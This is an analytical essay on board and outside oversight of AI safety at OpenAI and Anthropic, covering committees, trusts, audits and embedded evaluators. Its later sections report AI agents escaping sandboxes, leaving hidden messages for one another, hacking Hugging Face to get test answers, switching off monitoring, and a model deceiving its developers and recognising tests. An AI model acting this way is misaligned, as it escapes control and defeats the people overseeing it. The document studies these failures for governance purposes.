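One explanation of the board's defeat is that it could not verify what it was told. The outside directors did not know what the company's safety processes were, and they relied on Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's judgement without checking much of either. On this view, a better-informed board would have acted earlier, explained itself better and won. The other explanation is that the staff won because they could leave and take most of the company's value with them, and would have done so whatever the directors knew.

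Sutskever's change of sides is the best evidence that the threat to leave would probably have swayed even a board made up entirely of technical experts. He had more technical knowledge than any other director and had written the memo against Altman, as he confirmed at the trial. He has never said that he came to think Altman honest. Yet within three days he signed the letter because he thought the company would otherwise collapse.

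The speed of the reversal fits this too. If the dispute had been about facts, the reversal would have required new ones, and there is no sign that the directors learned anything between Friday and Wednesday that made Altman's earlier statements look more accurate. They did learn that nearly all the employees would leave, whereas Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way. The board lacked important knowledge about the staff's loyalties, which a better understanding of AI would not have provided.

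Weber's objection to the idea that indispensable people end up in charge is weaker here, because the slaves in his example had no rival employer waiting to take them all. OpenAI's staff did not need to hide anything from the directors to have leverage, because their expertise made them valuable to Microsoft and impossible for the board to replace within a week.

Poor information probably made the walkout easier to organise. The directors had little evidence, most of it second-hand, and they feared leaks and moved fast. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. The directors then gave the staff almost no reasons, so for five days the employees were the ones who lacked facts that the board held. If Murati had said publicly in November 2023 what she later said in court, some of the staff might have stayed. The company might have survived with 300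 of its 700 people, but nobody can know whether that many would have stayed. The evidence therefore suggests that the threat to leave caused the reversal, and that the board's weak evidence was one reason why nearly all the staff joined the threat.

In November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She said the directors had known it would be painful. She said we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures that involve more people with more perspectives.

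Such a board would be harder to mislead, because a chief executive would have to give the same false account to more people, who might compare what they had been told. But it could still have received the same letter on November 20. To withstand it, the directors would have needed to find out before the vote which senior researchers would stay, and to get Murati to agree to explain the decision to the rest. That would have meant telling more people in advance, and Sutskever believed Altman would stop the plan if he heard of it.

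## Board safety oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

In 2023 OpenAI's outside directors struggled to learn how well the company's safety processes worked. OpenAI has since created a board committee that can delay a release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting the company restructure. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, which severely tested this arrangement.

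### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman led it with Sam Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. In September, Altman left the committee, and it became a permanent oversight committee of the board.

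SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists the new membership. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and D'Angelo stayed on, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined them. Kolter could judge a test of an AI model himself and was not an OpenAI employee, unlike the leading researcher on the 2023 board.

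The committee can delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's safety concerns. Directors can realistically use this power because the result of refusing a proposal, which matters so much in Romer and Rosenthal's model, is mild here. A director can refuse an AI model without feeling that she has killed the product if it can return in a month with better safeguards.

Most decisions, though, start outside the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, gives the first judgement to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders. The group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. In Fama and Jensen's terms, management does much of the ratification and the committee monitors, with a right to step in. The committee works from what the advisory group and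 management send it, unless it asks for more.

### The undertakings of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, has checked them one by one.

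The most important concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. They must therefore be confident enough in a release to justify the risk to the public, not just to the company, and they still have to work out how confident they are.

The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he can attend its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

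Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Two formal delays could be a high rate of refusal compared with the Israeli boards, since a company makes far fewer major releases than routine decisions. But Kolter did not name the models or give the reasons for the delays. The committee may have caught something the staff had missed, or backed safety staff who already wanted more time.

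Not For Private Gain objects to the arrangement on several grounds. In September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The committee's members are part-time, and there was no public sign that it had its own staff, although the company had promised to supply the nonprofit with the people it needs. The committee was in much the same position as McNamara when he reviewed the nuclear war plan.

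The group also quotes Taylor's testimony that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lawyer had asked him whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, not whether it oversees the company.

The more serious problem is that OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a company can do a great deal of damage with a model it never intends to release, as OpenAI found in July.

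### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, placed its main safeguard in a different part of its structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, announced in 2023, is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority, as well as their own successors.

Anthropic's trustees do not vote on model releases. If they think a release was reckless, they can replace directors they have appointed, and the new directors can put pressure on the chief executive. This process is slow relative to model releases, but it gives the trustees a say in who sits on the company's board, which OpenAI's safety committee lacks. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors hold that power, and nearly all of them would be voting on their own seats.

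The trust has modest rights to information. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Under its October 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the trust before going ahead. Trustees therefore receive the reports in time to object, but they have no vote on the decision and need the expertise to spot any flaws.

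Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not said how large. When it announced the trust, Anthropic had defended this override on the grounds that nobody had tried such a structure before and the company needed a way to correct mistakes in its design. It added that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable argument for an override, but not for keeping the threshold secret.

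Fan and Nguyen discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Such a committee could easily coexist with a trust like Anthropic's, because the committee would examine decisions while the trust chooses the people who make them. Neither could easily counter a threat of mass resignation like the one that reversed Altman's dismissal.

### Commitments on paper

OpenAI and Anthropic can each revise their own safety policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's safety policy. The nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' published frameworks in December 2025, so its grades reflect what the companies promised to do. A company earns credit for a board committee if its framework gives one a role, even if that committee receives no information all year.

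In January 2026, a California law, SB 53, began requiring large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework within weeks in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputes this.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company. If the law now binds OpenAI mainly to the narrower document, a committee that wants the company to follow the broader one has to insist on that itself.

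### What the committee was told about the summer's incidents

In May 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in environments meant to isolate them. Some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. In July, hundreds of agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test.

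OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled the response did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered, so they had the service repaired and let the tests resume. In its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

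| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did | What is public about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Not known whether anyone told it |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the hacking test but advise that stopping it is not required | Not known whether anyone told it |
| July 4–8 | A service crashes, staff rebuild it, and tests resume | Not known whether anyone told it |
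| July 19–21 | A security alert leads staff to the agents, and OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | OpenAI says it is regularly briefing the committee on new controls |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI continues its investigation | OpenAI promises to go through the completed review with the committee |

The first clear evidence that the committee knew anything is in OpenAI's July 21 statement (OpenAI, 2026), which mentions briefings on the controls the company was adding and their effects. In another version, OpenAI also said it was carrying out its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI did not say when the committee first heard of the attack or what the committee had asked for. Not For Private Gain, writing after OpenAI published its findings in August, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

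The committee probably knew nothing of them in May or June, since even the leaders running the response in July had not connected them. That would make the failure different from Boeing's or the Post Office's, where senior managers or lawyers had bad news and did not pass it up. At OpenAI the information seems to have stopped several levels lower, with people who may not have realised it was bad news. Boeing's later rule that managers must report significant safety incidents within 24 hours would not have helped unless somebody had first recognised that what the team saw in May was significant.

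This was an information asymmetry, and Kolter's expertise could have been very useful if anyone had given him the information. If he had read one sentence saying that agents in a sealed environment had reached the internet, he would hardly have needed a briefing paper to see why it mattered. OpenAI could have given the committee a direct feed of such observations, however minor they seemed, and a staff member of its own to read them.

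Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own security team noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Both sides agree that the attack was already over by then.

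California filed that complaint on November 16, naming both the company and its nonprofit as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's view that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman replied in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that every major AI laboratory has the same problem and that the company has been transparent about it.

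No court has tested these allegations, but the committee could quickly check whether it has the full list of incidents that the attorney general says he can't get. It matters whether the committee had already read about all 80 or learned of them from the complaint. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

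### Who released GPT-6 Astra

Six weeks after disclosing its part in the attack, OpenAI decided to release a more capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, but it did not say who "we" were or mention the committee or a vote. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

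Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group should have made a recommendation on Astra, management should have approved it, and the committee should have overseen the decision. The public knows about as much about Astra's approval as the outside directors knew about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. All three steps may have been followed. Kolter has testified that his committee reviews models before release, and a review that ended in approval would leave no public trace.

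If the committee did review Astra, it had little to measure the model against. The Preparedness Framework contained no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain points out that the company declared Astra Critical without having done so. OpenAI had acknowledged the gap on August 18, when it promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and it paused some training while it strengthened its protections. Franklin Miller's analysts could show that the nuclear war plan broke its instructions because the instructions already existed. OpenAI's new protections may well have been good, but a committee can't do that kind of check if the same staff give it both the safeguards and the standard for judging them at about the same time.

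At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. She also said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks no private company should be the one making it. He calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention the committee.

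The company released one model and held back another within a month, and it published explanations of both decisions without mentioning its overseers. The second decision is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release even when stopping it is expensive. It provides much less evidence about the committee, which matters most when the staff want to go ahead and are wrong.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's procedure again in November, stating that decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open whether any particular decision must go to either body.

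### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano announced on September 9, between Astra's release and the cancellation of its successor, that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He had worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he would attend the company's board as an observer without a vote. He therefore appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that OpenAI had promised the attorneys general it would add by late October.

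In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) thinks AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, perhaps within several months, though it could take several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers, and progress could become extremely fast. He also points out that developers train agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seize resources and hide what they have done. He regards the recent incidents as evidence of this danger.

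He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

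The appointment improves the committee by giving Kolter a colleague who can check his judgement, which another generalist could not do. If the two disagree, the other members can ask each to answer the other, as Weber's princes did. Christiano's public estimate also gives an idea of what he is likely to want when a release is in doubt, and most directors offer no such guide. The appointment does not by itself give the committee more information. If the observations made in May had stayed with the team that made them, a second specialist on the committee would not have heard of them either.

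Speaking so frankly has a downside for the organisation. Two months later, California's complaint quoted word for word a sentence about catastrophic loss of control from Christiano's statement, attributing it to "current and former employees". The state was using a director's warning against the nonprofit whose board he had just joined. Other directors may decide to keep such worries out of writing, which would be a pity, because Christiano himself asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

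### When the staff cannot read the product either

Boeing's engineers could trace exactly how MCAS used its sensor, and Fujitsu's could find a fault in Horizon's code and log it. The knowledge the directors lacked was in somebody's head or files. An AI company's staff can examine the code that trains a model, but they can't read the weights that training produces. They mostly have to infer what a model will do from how it behaves in tests.

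A board can therefore receive a complete and honest report that is wrong. OpenAI's tests of Astra may be an example. The company built a simulation in which a model could attack surrounding computer systems instead of solving its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". Four weeks later, as Jackson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

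The two results do not contradict each other, since the tests were different and Astra often seemed to know that the institute's was a simulation. But a director who had seen only the first result would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Even if she had asked whether the test could catch a badly behaved model at all, she could have been truthfully reassured that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol more than half the time. The test could detect the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about, but Astra's was a different kind.

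A model that recognises tests makes this worse. If it misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, staff will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests and report that figure in good faith. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models realise they are being tested, and stop when this happens too often, in guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

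Even accurate safety figures can be hard for a lay director to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but somebody who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's own refusals, so the true chance could be much lower. The director would need to know how much those defences add, and she would depend on the people who built them to tell her.

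In the same guidelines, OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before resigning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argues that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release, and that the company relies too much on trial and error.

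Robinson left unhappy, and his account of the company's culture is only one person's view. But he and his former employer largely agree on the limits of testing, which in some ways helps a board. When the staff admit that they don't know enough, like the uninformed agent in Aghion and Tirole's model, the directors have a reason to wait even if they don't understand the test. The directors are at greater risk when the head of testing is confident and hasn't noticed what the test leaves out.

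In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety left and his department came under the vice-president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in a model's design. He may be right, and early advice is usually easier to act on than a late veto. But the board's safety committee now hears from a safety department whose superior is also responsible for research, so it has lost some of the benefit of hearing from two sides with different interests. OpenAI's agreements with four external evaluators in November, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, may restore some of that benefit.

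### Models that check models

OpenAI's staff increasingly depend on AI systems to do the work and to monitor it. Automated monitors read other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and the company suggests using agents to clean up training data. It also has its strongest models try to break out of its test environments. As models write more of the code, an engineer who approves a change may be in the same position as the director who approves a release. She has formal authority over a proposal that a model prepared and that is too long for her to read closely, and she judges it largely by whether it passes tests.

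This arrangement has already failed in places. OpenAI said the July tests ran without the safeguards it uses for its public products, and Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that the monitors of written reasoning "did not run" on those tests. California's lawsuit cites two later OpenAI reports, which the Associated Press summarises. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

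Each extra layer also adds a point where a warning can get lost. Suppose a monitor has to detect a problem, a researcher has to take it seriously, a manager has to pass it on and the committee has to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the committee acts on only 41% of problems. Appointing better directors so that the committee always acts on the warnings it receives would raise that to 51%. Improving the three earlier steps, or letting the committee hear from the lower levels directly, would help more.

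A board needs very little understanding of the models to test one useful control, the ability to halt their output. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November statement, describes an incident on September 20 in which a model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can halt the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. A director with no technical background could ask for a drill and time it. In May, however, nobody at OpenAI would have given the order, because the people who saw the agents' messages did not think there was an emergency.

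## Second opinions: auditors, outside evaluators and lay judges

A second set of specialists might have recognised the danger that OpenAI's own staff missed in May. But directors who can't judge their own staff's work can't judge outside specialists' work either. They can only check who chose the specialists, who pays them, what they may see, who receives their findings, and whether they can stop anything. The Post Office's board had a second opinion of sorts from Deloitte, but heard about it only from a manager.

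### Auditors who report to the board

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's risk management works. The team reports to the directors, usually through their audit committee, and is meant to be independent of senior management. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most advanced AI should also have internal audit teams, which none of them seemed to have at the time.

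Under the Three Lines Model, the usual arrangement, the people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal auditors stay out of this work and tell the board how far it can trust what the others report. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a new model is low-risk, and the head of internal audit might tell it that the method behind that rating is flawed.

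Before a release, such auditors could examine how the staff decided which tests to run. They could sit in on discussions of awkward results and compare what the company did with what it promised in its safety framework. Employees could also bring them concerns without going through a manager. Directors with no technical training can act on much of this, because they don't need to understand a test to see that the staff promised to run it and didn't.

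*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and incident response), or the company's governance, meaning who decides and who can overrule them. Governance audits are the cheapest, stay valid the longest, and are the easiest for a lay board to follow. But a company can pass one while its technology is failing. The credit-reporting firm Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures in 2017, yet it left a known software flaw unrepaired and attackers exploited it. Model audits get closest to the danger, but they require rare skills and their findings go out of date quickly.

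Auditors' conclusions are limited by the evidence they have seen. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, while interviews and incident records show what its people do. To find out whether a technical safeguard works, auditors usually need logs, test results or the model itself. If the company withholds some of this evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited" assurance instead of "reasonable" assurance and explain why. The level of assurance is one of the few signs of a technical check's quality that a layperson can read directly.

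Employees make well-informed auditors and can work within the company's own security arrangements, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An auditor who came from the safety team may also have to audit controls she designed. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may be selling it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary.

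Timing is also a problem. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues note that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and adding some automated checks and quick six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents.

The company pays its internal auditors, and Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. This can happen without any improper order, because auditors need managers' cooperation every week and some will hope to work for those managers later. A board can reduce the danger by choosing the head of audit itself and meeting that person without managers present. It can do less about the shortage of people who understand both auditing and advanced AI.

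Internal auditors also can't stop a release themselves, only warn directors who can. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, though companies that already take risk seriously are probably more willing to pay for good auditors. For AI developers, the case for internal audit still rests on argument and analogy. That case is fairly strong when directors aren't being told things, because an auditor can go and look. It is weaker when nobody in the field knows how to test for a danger, since the auditors won't know either.

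### Six days at OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

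OpenAI first gave the outside evaluators two days at its offices. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Their work did not cover the agents' earlier escapes during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's directors could therefore learn a good deal from the report about the agents' behaviour, but not whether management had responded well, which is the part a board is responsible for.

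The investigators took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They gave OpenAI a private report and then published their findings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms. It allowed them to publish 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. In return, the investigators could say whether a deletion mattered, and they stated that none did except where the published report said so.

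The investigators also disclosed a less obvious pressure. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission is more useful to a lay reader than a bare claim of complete independence, because it shows where to expect gentle wording.

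The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt complaining that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, so the second set of experts was also taking something on trust. Like Kistiakowsky in Omaha, the three investigators had skill and access but very little time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including finding which training had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

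### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators could watch a model being trained and question the people training it, instead of testing the finished product or arriving after an accident.

Anthropic and OpenAI soon clashed with evaluators over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all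 its discussions. It said it let evaluators it already knew decide what to publish, but kept the right to approve reports from firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes having no shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it. Accenture fits these criteria awkwardly because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for its evaluation directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is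 large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has a business relationship to protect. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie.

OpenAI's programme had a difficult start. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, the dismissals will probably lead some employees to tell evaluators less, and a board that relies on evaluators will then learn less too.

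On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
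| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for the results of its actions.)

These are serious organisations with access to material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models and training data, but each sees only part of the company. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve who is on an assessment team and choose which employees the team interviews, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points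 out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

These limits would have mattered in May, when one internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another. An assessor confined to one training run and a list of approved employees would have learned of this only if it had happened in that run or if somebody on the list had known about it and thought it worth mentioning. An assessor who could read the staff's ordinary messages would have had a better chance of finding out.

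The terms for Apollo's interviews at OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are meant to protect OpenAI's secrets while letting evaluators report. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right helps lay readers considerably, because they can draw their own conclusions from a refusal once they know that something is missing.

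Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. His judgement is fair on the evidence so far.

OpenAI redacts reports to keep secrets from its competitors, a reason that doesn't apply to the copy its own directors receive. The board's safety committee could ask for every assessor's full findings and hear from the assessors without managers in the room. It could also refuse to consider a release until it had done both. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Directors, unlike the evaluators, can give the findings that weight.

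### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies signed an accord at the White House at the end of September 2026. It provides for a board committee and, as CNBC quotes it, encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the accord is voluntary, each company chooses its own auditor or evaluator, which has no power under the accord to stop anything. Payment, access and reporting were still unsettled when CNBC wrote about it.

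OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro, and Anthropic mentions the accord in its own announcement. For these two companies, the accord is therefore more a reason to continue with the evaluators they had already promised than an additional check. The words "or evaluator" also allow for reviews unlike an audit, which normally checks a company against a standard. An evaluator might investigate a single question for six weeks.

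Pairing a checker with a board committee is sensible, because an unfavourable report is of little use unless somebody with the power to act reads it. However, the checker and the committee have to be in direct contact. If managers choose the checker and summarise its report for the committee, the directors will depend on managers for their information, as the Post Office's board did.

Illinois law will require audits from 2028. A company can't drop a legal duty when the findings become embarrassing, as it could a pledge. But the duty doesn't guarantee that directors will hear or understand the findings, and AI companies will have released several more generations of models before it begins.

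### Judges who couldn't read the story

Two sets of experts advising a board may disagree. Economists have reasons to think that a layperson can learn from rival informants. AI safety researchers, who want to know how people might supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, have tested a similar idea using short stories instead of safety reports.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked human judges difficult questions about a story the judges were not allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge genuine quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges chose correctly after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.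 The debates were also about a third shorter.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as the debaters. Human judges who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had only the question. When the judge was a weaker AI model, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because it could have helped the dishonest debater just as much.

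Skilful speakers seem to help listeners reach the right answer only when someone argues each side. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with less capable AI ones and found signs that more skilful speakers improve debates but worsen consultancies, in which one speaker argues alone. A board that hears only one team's polished presentation is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

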